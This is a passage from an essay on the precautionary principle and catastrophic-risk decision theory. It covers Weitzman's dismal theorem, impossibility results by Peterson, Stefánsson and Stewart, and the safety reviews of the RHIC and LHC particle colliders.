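Sometimes an expected-value calculation leads to as much caution as a threshold would. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change, using "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Phillips-Robins illustrates the difference with American share prices. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve, the largest rise in 150 years would have been about 16 percent, but it was actually 50.3 percent.

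For the climate, the important quantity is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Phillips-Robins cites an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimate of a 90 percent chance of between 2 and 5 degrees, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more. Warming above about 6 degrees is very unlikely if the distribution is a bell curve, but if it has a fat tail, there is more than a 1 percent chance of over 10 degrees. Scientists don't know which is right because they have no comparable warming to learn from.

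Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from such a tail is infinite. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that whenever people become ten times poorer, an extra pound becomes a hundred times more valuable to them. There is a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that makes them 10 times poorer, a 1 in 100 chance of one that makes them 100 times poorer, and so on without end. Compared with a pound today, the expected value of a pound set aside for these disasters is:

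(1/10 × 100) + (1/100 × 10,000) + (1/1,000 × 1,000,000) + … = 10 + 100 + 1,000 + …

This sum has no limit, so people should give up almost everything they have to prepare. If the probabilities fell faster, to 1 in 1,000, then 1 in a million and so on, the sum would be 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, which is about 0.11. The result depends on how quickly the probabilities fall in the part of the distribution with the least evidence.

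The economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had exaggerated the danger. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) summarises the exchange. Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe would require an unusually sensitive climate, unusually severe damage, and unusual complacency among scientists and governments as the warning signs appeared. If each had a 1 in 20 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 8,000. But they may not be independent, since a more sensitive climate would probably also cause more damage and leave governments less time to respond.

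Nordhaus also warned that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about infinitely bad outcomes, and might even start wars now to prevent shifts in power in the distant future.

Weitzman answered with an example about fire insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner that she doesn't need it because houses like hers rarely burn down, and another tells her that she does. Even if both seem equally credible, she shouldn't toss a coin, because she would lose much more by wrongly trusting the first than by wrongly trusting the second.

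In Rendall's numerical version, the homeowner gives a 60 percent chance that the right annual probability of a fire is 1 in 10,000, and a 40 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046. If the insurance would be worth $500,000 to her after a fire, its expected value is $230 a year. She should buy it for $200, even though it would be worth only $50 if she used just the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which she considers more likely.

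Nordhaus is right that an infinite loss would make the calculation useless, because every policy would look equally bad. But Rendall thinks Weitzman only meant that the loss could be extremely large, and Broome points out that there must be a limit to how bad anything can be for a finite species on a finite planet.

A limit on how bad a disaster can be makes the calculation possible, but the result may depend heavily on where the limit is. In the simplified example, the sum is 1,110 if the worst possible disaster makes people 1,000 times poorer, and 11,110 if it makes them 10,000 times poorer. Phillips-Robins therefore advises policymakers to treat such results as a rough guide and to support them with other reasons.

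This reasoning could also reverse the decision about A, even with a gain of 1,000. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the catastrophe would cause a loss of 2 million units instead of 5,000. The expected loss from a catastrophe is then 0.9 × 5,000 + 0.1 × 2,000,000 = 204,500 units. At the high estimate of the catastrophe's probability, A's expected value is 1,000 − 2,045 = −1,045, so a ban is better. At the low estimate, A's expected value is still about 998. So expected value can support the same decision as the cap, but only if the catastrophe might be hundreds of times worse than the regulator first thought.

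Broome doubts that the number of deaths alone can justify such a figure. He cites World Health Organization reports that the climate change likely to happen will kill tens of millions of people. A 1 in 100 chance of killing billions also amounts to tens of millions of expected deaths. So the catastrophe dominates the calculation only if something besides the number of deaths makes it worse.

If the loss of future generations counts as a loss, even a very small chance of extinction could outweigh almost any ordinary benefit. Broome estimates conservatively that extinction in the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of people from existing. But most people think that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, which Broome calls the "intuition of neutrality". Someone who believes this needs another explanation of why extinction would be so much worse than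 the deaths it involves. The regulator therefore can't use expected value to decide how cautious to be until she has taken a position on whether it is bad that future people never exist, which is one of the hardest questions in moral philosophy.

People often get better results by following a rule than by calculating the best action each time, so even someone who holds that consequences are what matter can keep a firm rule. On this basis, Rendall defends Jonas's advice to give priority to prophecies of doom, as a rule that forbids gambles with apocalyptic stakes. To avoid paralysis, he would limit the rule to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and extreme climate change, where there are good grounds for thinking that one course of action is riskier than another.

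A regulator could defend her cap in the same way. Suppose fifty developers each claim that their project will gain 1,000 units, but only one is right and the other projects will gain 10 each. At the high estimate of risk, the good project is worth 950 units and each of the others is worth −40. If she can't tell them apart and approves them all, the total is 950 − 49 × 40 = −1,010 units. She does better by refusing all fifty, even though she loses the good project. But if a trial could safely identify that project, she would have no good reason to refuse it.

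## Formal limits on trading safety against benefits

A regulator might reject every option that exceeds a risk threshold and then pick the most beneficial of the rest. She would accept more risk for greater benefits below the threshold, but would not exceed it for any benefit. Since 2006, philosophers have proved that some ways of combining precaution with trade-offs are impossible.

An impossibility result starts from a list of conditions that each look reasonable and proves that no rule can satisfy them all. A coffee drinker, for example, might believe three things:

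- One more grain of sugar never makes a cup worse.
- A cup with five spoonfuls is worse than a cup with none.
- Her ranking is transitive: if one cup is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

If she adds the sugar one grain at a time, each cup is at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the cup with five spoonfuls is at least as good as the cup with none, which contradicts her second belief. The proof doesn't establish which belief is wrong, but she should probably give up the one about single grains, since a grain could make the coffee very slightly worse without her tasting it.

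### Peterson's two theorems

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to "fatal" outcomes, Peterson's term for outcomes bad enough to call for precaution. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) gives the example of a government that can allow or forbid a pesticide. The crops might improve, they might not, or they might improve while 1,000 people a year die, which is the fatal outcome. The government has no numerical probabilities, but it can say that one outcome is more likely than another.

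One of Peterson's theorems is that a strict rule for comparing acts conflicts with a condition he calls covariance. Under the rule, the act less likely to end in a fatal outcome is better, and acts equally likely to do so are equally good. Covariance requires that, other things being equal, an act is better the less likely a bad outcome is.

Suppose two laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. A pandemic from the first would have a 90% chance of killing a million people and a 10% chance of killing a billion. For the second, these probabilities are reversed. The laboratories are equally good under the strict rule, but under covariance the first is better.

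This theorem is a weak objection to precaution, because the conflict comes entirely from the clause about ties. A defender of precaution can drop that clause and let severity or benefits decide between equally risky acts.

Peterson's other theorem is more troubling because it uses a much weaker rule, which I will call the difference rule. It applies to two acts whose fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. If one act is "sufficiently" more likely to end in its fatal outcome, the other act is better. Peterson left "sufficiently" vague on purpose, and thought that no advocate of the principle could reasonably reject a rule this weak. He combined it with three conditions:

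- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not better. For example, a drug that works at least as well as its rival in every patient can't be the worse choice.
- **Total order.** The rule can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive.
- **Archimedes.** Some non-negligible change in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly balances a given change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.

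Boyer-Kassem explains Archimedes with an example adapted from Steel. An act has a 25 percent chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. If the chance of gaining 10 falls to 15 percent and the chance of gaining 5 rises to 35 percent, the act's expected value falls by 0.5. If the chances of losing 10 and losing 5 then change in the same way, the expected value rises by 0.5, so the two changes cancel out.

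Peterson proved that no rule can satisfy all four conditions. He attributed the conflict to the difference rule, and therefore to every version of the precautionary principle that implies it.

The Archimedes condition is much easier to challenge than the other two. Steel objects that a regulator without numerical estimates can't find an exact balance between risk and benefit. She may know that the evidence for a catastrophe has gone from "minimal" to "some" and that the likely benefit has gone from "good" to "excellent", but she can't tell whether the second change exactly offsets the first.

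### Small differences that add up

Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* avoids Steel's objection by using a weaker condition, Weak Archimedes. Under this condition, better prospects of ordinary goods can at least make up for some increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe, but they don't have to balance it exactly. Stefánsson thinks most people accept this. One of his examples is that people support artificial intelligence research despite warnings of catastrophe because they hope for fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses.

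He proves, without using dominance, that Weak Archimedes, the difference rule and transitivity are inconsistent. His only technical assumption is that the likelihood of a catastrophe can rise enough for the difference to count as sufficient. The following licences, with invented figures, show how the conflict arises.

| Licence | Benefit | Annual chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 10 in 100,000 |
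| B | 20 | 16 in 100,000 |
| C | 30 | 22 in 100,000 |

Suppose a regulator chooses the safer option when two risks differ by at least 10 in 100,000, and otherwise chooses the option with greater benefits. Option B is 6 in 100,000 riskier than A but has greater benefits, so she prefers B to A. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But C is 12 in 100,000 riskier than A, so she must also prefer A to C, which makes her preferences circular.

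An applicant who controlled the order of the comparisons could obtain any of the three licences. If the regulator compares A with B and then the winner with C, she grants C. If she starts with B and C, she grants A, and if she starts with A and C, she grants B.

This is a very good reason not to ignore small differences in risk between options. Ignoring them is the same mistake the coffee drinker makes. A fixed threshold avoids it because, with a limit of 15 in 100,000, A passes and the others fail, whatever order she considers them in.

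### What a threshold gives up

Stefánsson also examines a threshold version of the principle. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, and the likelihood of catastrophe is above the threshold for only one of them, the other is better. This version is consistent with transitivity, because the regulator can put every option at or below the threshold ahead of every option above it, then rank the options within each group by some other standard.

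The threshold version does violate Weak Archimedes, though. Suppose the limit is 10 in 1 million and an option is exactly at it. Any increase in risk would put the option over the limit, so no benefit could make up for it. Below the limit, the regulator can still accept a rise from 2 to 6 in 1 million in return for a better vaccine.

Stefánsson therefore weakens his condition again, so that it no longer covers options exactly at the threshold. He then proves that the threshold version and this weaker condition conflict with what he calls Sub-alternative Dominance, the principle that if one option is at least as good as another in each of its parts, it is at least as good overall. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year.

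The condition applies only when the parts don't affect each other. A person might prefer having a few drinks to having none on any given evening, but prefer never drinking to drinking every evening. That is perfectly reasonable if each evening's drinking makes the next one more harmful, and Stefánsson excludes such cases. The conflict arises even without them, as in this invented example with two industries and a limit of 10 in 1 million:

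| Policy | Farming alone | Mining alone | Both industries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict rules | Benefit 10, risk 4 in 1 million | Benefit 10, risk 4 in 1 million | Benefit 20, risk about 8 in 1 million |
| Loose rules | Benefit 20, risk 6 in 1 million | Benefit 20, risk 6 in 1 million | Benefit 40, risk about 12 in 1 million |

In each industry both policies pass, so the regulator prefers loose rules for their benefits. For the two industries together, loose rules fail and she prefers strict ones. Someone maximising expected value would not switch like this. If a catastrophe means a loss of *L* units, loose rules are better for one industry when 10 is greater than 2*L*/1,000,000, and better for both when 20 is greater than 4*L*/1,000,000. Both conditions hold exactly when *L* is below 5 million.

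This restates the problem of cumulative risk more precisely. I think it is much less serious than a circular ranking. A household with £100 can afford either of two £60 coats but not both, and nobody thinks its budget is irrational. A limit on total risk works the same way. Stefánsson allows that such a conflict may not count as an inconsistency, and in his later paper on the trilemma he notes that many other rules also lead to conflicting recommendations when small harms add up.

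A related condition, event-wise dominance, is harder to give up. It requires that if a regulator would prefer an option whichever of several events occurred, she should prefer it before she knows which will occur. Stefánsson points out that his proof doesn't work with events in place of industries. The overall risk is an average of the risks under each event, so it can't be above the limit if all of those risks are below it.

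A threshold rule can still violate event-wise dominance when the options pass under some events and fail under others. Suppose two theories about a virus are equally likely. Under the first, the risk is 9 in 1 million with loose rules and 1 in 1 million with strict rules. Under the second, it is 15 in 1 million with either. Loose rules have greater benefits. With the same limit of 10 in 1 million, the regulator would choose loose rules if she knew the first theory was right, because both policies pass. She would also choose them if she knew the second was right, because both fail and are equally dangerous. But when she doesn't know which is right, the overall risk is 12 in 1 million with loose rules and 8 in 1 million with strict rules, so she must choose strict rules.

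But while she doesn't know which theory is right, the average risk is 12 in 1 million with loose rules and 8 in 1 million with strict ones, so she chooses strict rules. The industry could then pay for a study to identify the right theory, knowing that any answer would lead her to loosen the rules. She can avoid this particular problem by using the highest credible estimate instead of the average. That estimate is 15 in 1 million for both policies, so she chooses loose rules from the start.

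### Stewart's generalisation

Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson's conditions assume a known list of outcomes, while many people think the precautionary principle matters most when the list is incomplete. For example, nobody had listed a fatal human brain disease as a possible outcome of an illness in cows. Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's Archimedes condition puts fatal and ordinary outcomes on one scale, when people call an outcome fatal precisely because ordinary benefits can't make up for it.

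Peterson replied that a similar theorem could probably cover values that people can't compare. Boyer-Kassem doubted it and stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that an extension to deep uncertainty is possible if the regulator can use a set of probability assignments instead of just one. One event then counts as at least as likely as another only if it is at least as likely under every assignment in the set. Suppose credible probabilities of a laboratory escape range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, and the probability of a natural outbreak is 1 in 10,000. The regulator can't say which is more likely, and she doesn't need to for Stewart's theorems to apply.

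To allow for values that can't be compared, he assumes only that the regulator finds at least one option acceptable in any set she faces, not that she can rank the options. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good, or because nothing settles which is better.

For instance, a government might rank a strict lockdown above a mild one, and a mild one above none, when it considers health, but reverse the order when it considers freedom. Stewart discusses an approach in which an option is acceptable if it comes first in at least one ranking. The strict lockdown and no lockdown are then both acceptable, although neither is better than the other. The mild lockdown is not acceptable, because it never comes first.

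Stewart proves from these minimal assumptions that the strict rule and covariance conflict even without Peterson's dominance and ordering conditions. But the conflict still depends on the clause about ties, which Stewart concedes a defender might reject.

His other theorem restates the difference rule in terms of acceptability. Under this version, an option is unacceptable if it is sufficiently more likely than another to end in catastrophe. The rule applies when each option has one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is more choiceworthy than the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. Stewart shows that this conflicts with a very modest condition about trade-offs, which is that in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, one option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe but is still acceptable.

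This answers the objection about incomparable values. If a defender says that a risky but valuable project is neither better nor worse than a safer one, and that the regulator may choose either, she accepts the riskier project in at least one case, which the difference rule forbids.

But the theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the condition about trade-offs is little more than a denial of the difference rule. Under the difference rule, a sufficiently riskier option is never acceptable, and the condition requires that such an option sometimes is. Stewart describes his condition as weaker than Stefánsson's, and it is weaker in that it needs only one pair of options and only requires the riskier one to be acceptable. But it is stronger in another way, because the increase in risk has to be large enough to trigger the difference rule, while Stefánsson's condition can be satisfied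 by smaller increases.

A defender therefore learns more from Stefánsson's theorem, since she might well have believed in both the difference rule and small trade-offs without noticing that they conflict. Stewart's main contribution is to show that she can't escape by appealing to imprecise probabilities or incomparable values.

He doesn't extend the results to dangers that nobody has listed. The list of possibilities can be provisional and vague, but he doubts the precautionary principle has any interesting use without a list.

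### The threshold rule, condition by condition

The threshold rule in a precautionary safety assessment goes further than Stefánsson's version because it also covers how to choose among options on the same side of the limit. The regulator compares benefits if several options pass, and takes the least dangerous option if none does. These additions affect how well the rule performs.

| Condition | Does the rule satisfy it? | Where it fails |
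| --- | --- | --- |
| Total order, including transitivity | Yes, once she has fixed how to summarise the estimates | Nowhere |
| Dominance and covariance | Only if she still counts risks below the limit | Potentially anywhere below the limit |
| Difference rule | No | Below the limit, where a large enough benefit can outweigh a sufficient difference in risk |
| Weak Archimedes | No | At the limit, and everywhere above it |
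| Sub-alternative Dominance | No | Where the parts pass but the whole fails |
| Event-wise dominance | Not if she averages the estimates | Where an option passes under some events and fails under others |

Weak Archimedes fails above the limit as well as at it, because the instruction there is to take the least dangerous option. If two options above the limit have risks of 20 and 21 in 1 million, no benefit can justify the second. A regulator who dislikes this could allow some trade-offs when nothing is safe enough, which would confine the failure to the limit itself.

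Violations of Sub-alternative Dominance can also occur when each risk is far below the limit. If each of a hundred chemicals carries a fiftieth of the permitted risk, their total risk is about twice the limit.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, criticises rules that ignore possibilities below some probability, because people who follow them are indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A regulator who ignored every risk under 1 in 100,000 would see no difference between a risk of 1 in 200,000 and one of 1 in 10 million, even if the safer option cost nothing. To avoid this, she should allow trade-offs below the limit but still count the remaining risk as a drawback.

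Barrington also objects that the results of such rules depend on how people describe the world. If a virus has a 1 in 60,000 chance of escaping, the regulator takes the risk seriously. If an applicant divides the escape into ten equally likely routes, each has a 1 in 600,000 chance and she ignores them all. To prevent this, she has to add up the chances of every route to the catastrophe before comparing the total with her limit.

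### Ways out

Some defenders reject continuity, the standard condition behind these trade-offs. Under continuity, it can be reasonable to risk any outcome, however bad, if its probability is small enough and the alternative prize is good enough. Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Steel have developed a "lexical" rule that drops this condition, and Stefánsson explains and criticises their rule. Under the rule, the regulator chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers other costs and benefits only to break a tie. The rule satisfies every other axiom of expected utility theory, including transitivity.

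It is also extremely demanding. In the earlier example of three bird-flu licences, it requires refusal because refusal is safer than stricter containment, and would do so even if the benefit of containment were a million times larger.

Stefánsson argues that the lexical rule also faces a trilemma. Suppose a government decides that 10,000 patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Every reliable expert predicts at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then the least trustworthy expert predicts 10,000. Hardly anyone believes this forecast, and it is only one patient higher, but it means there is some chance of a catastrophe, so under the rule no economic gain could justify staying open.

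The government could make the definition of a catastrophe vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophic one. But then it can move through a series of policies, each adding one patient and some money, until the number of patients is clearly catastrophic. It prefers each policy to the one before, but prefers the first to the last. If it instead forbids both options whenever the answer is unclear, it cannot act.

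Outcomes such as human extinction have a much clearer boundary, so the definition causes less trouble. But under the lexical rule, even the tiniest difference in probability is still decisive. Bartha and his co-authors defend the rule partly as a useful approximation that may work better in practice than calculations that need precise figures. Stefánsson accepts that they may be right about that.

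A threshold rule has a milder form of the same problem. If the limit is sharp, tiny differences matter at the limit, and if it is vague, the rule can produce a cycle like the one between licences A, B and C. Raising requirements in small steps reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

Other defenders could restrict the principle to cases of complete ignorance about likelihoods, which Stefánsson's results don't cover because they assume that the regulator can make some comparisons of likelihood. But he thinks people are almost never that ignorant. A government considering solar geoengineering, for instance, may have good grounds to think it would make a warming catastrophe less likely, even if it can't say by how much. It would also be odd to abandon a precautionary rule once the regulator learned that one option was more dangerous than another. And the restriction is of little use for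 a threshold rule, because comparing a risk with a limit is itself a comparison of likelihoods.

According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Peterson would restrict the principle differently, keeping it only as a guide to what policymakers should believe when the science is uncertain. This use includes a preference for false positives and a requirement to consider all expert views. The theorems concern rules for choosing between acts, so they don't apply to this use or to the procedural parts of a precautionary safety assessment, such as listing possible outcomes and reviewing decisions. They still apply when the regulator has to choose a measure at the end.

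A third possibility is to accept that some options cannot be ranked against each other. A regulator could avoid the first step of the cycle by refusing to say whether B's extra benefit makes up for its extra risk. She would be giving up Weak Archimedes in that case, which is less extreme than saying that no benefit could ever be enough. She would still have to decide which options are acceptable, and Stewart's theorem applies to that decision.

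### Expected value and a two-stage rule

None of these results shows that a regulator should maximise expected value under deep uncertainty. A regulator with one reliable probability for every outcome could do so and avoid the contradictions. But when credible estimates of the risk range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, each option has many expected values, and the theorems give no basis for choosing among them. Picking one estimate could make the regulator's choices consistent, but they could still be wrong.

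Stewart suggests a compromise that uses the whole range of estimates. The regulator first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one credible estimate, a test from the philosopher Isaac Levi. She then chooses the one whose lowest expected value across the credible estimates is highest. She weighs trade-offs first, then uses precaution to choose among the remaining options.

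This works well in the earlier example of a project that the regulator can allow as proposed (A), allow with strict limits (B) or ban. If A gains 10 units, A is best at the low estimates of risk and B at the high ones. She discards the ban, which is never best, and then chooses B because its lowest expected value is higher than A's. If A gains 1,000 units instead, A is best at every estimate, so she chooses it. She would choose B in both cases under a cap of 1 in 1,000, and the ban in both under the lexical rule.

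The theorems still apply to the compromise. When A gains 1,000, the regulator accepts the more dangerous option however large the difference in risk, so she no longer follows the difference rule.

It can also discard a safe middle course, much as the earlier approach ruled out the mild lockdown. Suppose two theories about a virus are credible. One laboratory design is worth 10 units under the first theory and −1 under the second, another is worth −1 and 10, and a cautious design is worth 4 under both. The cautious design never has the highest expected value, because however likely each theory is, at least one of the other designs has an expected value of 4.5 or more. The regulator therefore discards it and has to choose a design that may do harm over one that was sure to do some good. To keep the cautious design, she would have to put precaution first, as Bartha and his co-authors do, and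 accept that she will sometimes turn down very large benefits.

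## Two cases: particle colliders and frontier AI

The impossibility theorems concern a regulator who already has a limit to apply. When Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start a new particle collider in 1999, some people feared that it could destroy the Earth, and nobody had agreed how unlikely that had to be for the collider to run. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier AI, do publish limits in advance. But they define these limits mostly by what a model can do, because experts disagree widely about the probability that it will cause a catastrophe.

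### The Brookhaven reviews

Brookhaven built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter about the danger of black holes, with a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that Wilczek tried to calm this fear but added that the collider might produce "strangelets", a hypothetical new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the comment still set off a surge of media inquiries.

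The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists for a report, and Wilczek was one of them. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three mechanisms:

- A black hole could form and swallow the matter around it.
- The collisions could tip empty space into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light.
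- A strangelet could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

They dismissed black holes because gravity in these collisions would be about 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force. They assessed the second mechanism using cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide naturally. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has set off such a change. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so they put the risk below 2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

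The risk from strangelets took more work to assess. A disaster would require four things: strange matter is stable in large amounts, tiny lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous, a collider can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in, but a negative one would attract nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. Using a model designed to overestimate production, they put the chance that RHIC would make one typical dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

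They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere, and cosmic rays have hit it for about five billion years. If one dangerous strangelet had come to rest there, it would have converted the whole Moon. So if the Moon has had *N* relevant collisions, the chance of a dangerous strangelet in each is probably below 1/*N*, and the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10¹¹/*N*. *N* depends on which collisions count as relevant, and the numbers below allow for strangelets that would break up before they stopped.

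| Collisions counted | Number on the Moon (*N*) | Upper bound on the risk from RHIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron with iron, at lower energies | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron, at lower energies | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

The last row is the most like the real experiment, and it provides no reassurance. The reviewers preferred the first row because theory suggests that lower energies are better for making strangelets and that iron is heavy enough. Their choice is reasonable, but it means the bound depends on theory after all.

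*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) tried to close another gap. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at almost the speed of light and probably break up, while one made in a collider could be nearly at rest. The paper therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which can also produce slow strangelets. These would end up in newly formed stars and destroy them in supernova-like explosions. Since astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, the paper calculated that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below 1 in 50 million.

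This bound has a gap too. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examines how such bounds could fail. If strangelets decayed after a fraction of a second, they would vanish from space long before a star formed, but could still have time to start growing at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues considered this contrived, but accepted that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory bound.

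### Kent's critique

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether these bounds would be good enough even if they were correct. He stressed that they were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. But someone who relies on a bound alone should be willing to go ahead if the true risk equaled the bound.

With a world population of six billion, the expected deaths are:

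- 1 in 50 million × 6 billion = 120
- 1 in 100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000.

The most likely number of deaths is still zero in both cases, but Kent argues that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people. He assumes that society is averse to risk, and that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one. He thinks no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, for instance through radiation. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But to reject Kent's conclusion, De Rújula would have to explain why a death matters less when everyone else dies too.

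Kent also found plain errors. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound allows a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, so over that period the chance of destroying the Earth could be as high as 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar mistake in the first version of their report, where they described bounds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, tightened their calculations and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

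In a note added in 2015, he explained that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true risk equaled one of the bounds, the Moon would still have had a 37 percent chance of surviving. Bounds with 95 percent confidence would be about three times higher, which would raise the 60,000 expected deaths to about 180,000.

None of the reviewers had compared their figures with the limits that governments set for other dangers. Kent did this with British rules on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year, and the accidents it had in mind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five deaths as typical, the same standard for six billion people is:

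10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

He concluded that an acceptable risk of global catastrophe should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The Board said future generations should have at least as much protection as people alive now. If the population stays at ten billion for the next billion years and each person lives for a century, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the present population. Including these future lives lowers his limit to about 10⁻²² a year, a step he admits is controversial.

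The Board's nuclear waste standard limited the risk to the people most exposed, and a 1 in a million annual chance of global catastrophe would keep each person's risk at that limit. Kent turns the standard into a cap on total expected deaths of 0.000005 a year. A single driver with a 1 in 40,000 annual chance of dying on the road accounts for five times that many expected deaths. Societies therefore do not apply such a cap consistently, and 10⁻¹⁵ is a poor guide to the risks they accept.

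But even a far weaker cap would have excluded most of the published bounds. To keep expected deaths over ten years below one, the risk must be less than about 1 in 6 billion. Only the bound in the first row of the table is low enough; it implies 0.12 expected deaths.

Critics objected that Kent counted the risks of the experiment but not its benefits. He replied that his comparison with 120 certain deaths already accounts for the benefits, because people would refuse to authorise RHIC if it were certain to kill that many people, even though they knew it would advance science. He conceded that benefits might justify a limit less strict than 10⁻¹⁵. The research could lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a much smaller chance of catastrophe. But this would show only that the risk was worth taking, whereas Brookhaven had told the public that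 the risk was negligible.

This is a good reply to anyone who defends the bounds. It does less to support the stricter limit, because nobody would reject an experiment with 0.000005 expected deaths if it had a worthwhile benefit.

Some people at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and at Brookhaven had discussed an "asteroid test", under which a human-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly 1 in a billion a year. Kent was unconvinced by this comparison with natural risk. Everyone alive will die of something within about 120 years, but an industry that killed another 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths on the grounds that they hardly changed the total.

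Kent deliberately left aside the theoretical case for safety, which the reviewers considered conclusive. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory contains a serious mistake. To meet Kent's limit, the annual chance of a catastrophe would then have to be below 1 in a trillion even if the theory were wrong. The chance could plausibly be that low, since a mistake in the theory does not mean that strangelets are dangerous, but it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate it. Kent therefore showed that the observational bounds were not enough by themselves, rather than that RHIC was too dangerous to run.

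His recommendations do not depend on his exact limit. He recommends that institutions agree on a limit for acceptable risk before they need one, start safety research well before the experiment, and include experts who have no stake in the result. For RHIC, he thought more theoretical work and careful preliminary experiments could have made the bounds much tighter.

### What later collider reviews changed

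RHIC began operating in 2000, and no disaster followed. That is weak evidence of safety, because a machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly run without incident too. RHIC's measurements were more informative. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used them to reassess the risk from strangelets at CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The particles produced at RHIC closely fitted a simple model based on temperature and density. The model predicts that, if strangelets exist at all, the LHC would produce fewer of them than RHIC.

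The argument about black holes changed much more. In 1999, physicists ruled them out on the grounds that gravity was far too weak. Some theorists then suggested that space might have extra dimensions, in which case gravity could be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to create tiny black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes the earlier assurances as substantially mistaken. In 2003, a CERN group concluded that any black holes the LHC created would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. Most physicists believe Hawking radiation exists, but nobody has observed it directly.

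The 2008 review therefore also considered black holes that do not evaporate. Cosmic rays at least as energetic as the LHC's collisions have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The familiar difficulty is that black holes made by cosmic rays would be moving fast, and might fly straight through the planet. Ellis and colleagues answer this in stages:

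- Electrically charged black holes would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both still exist.
- Neutral ones might pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and these stars have survived too.
- If there are seven or more dimensions, a black hole would take billions of years to do the Earth any harm. If there are only five or six, astronomers would see the damage to dense stars.

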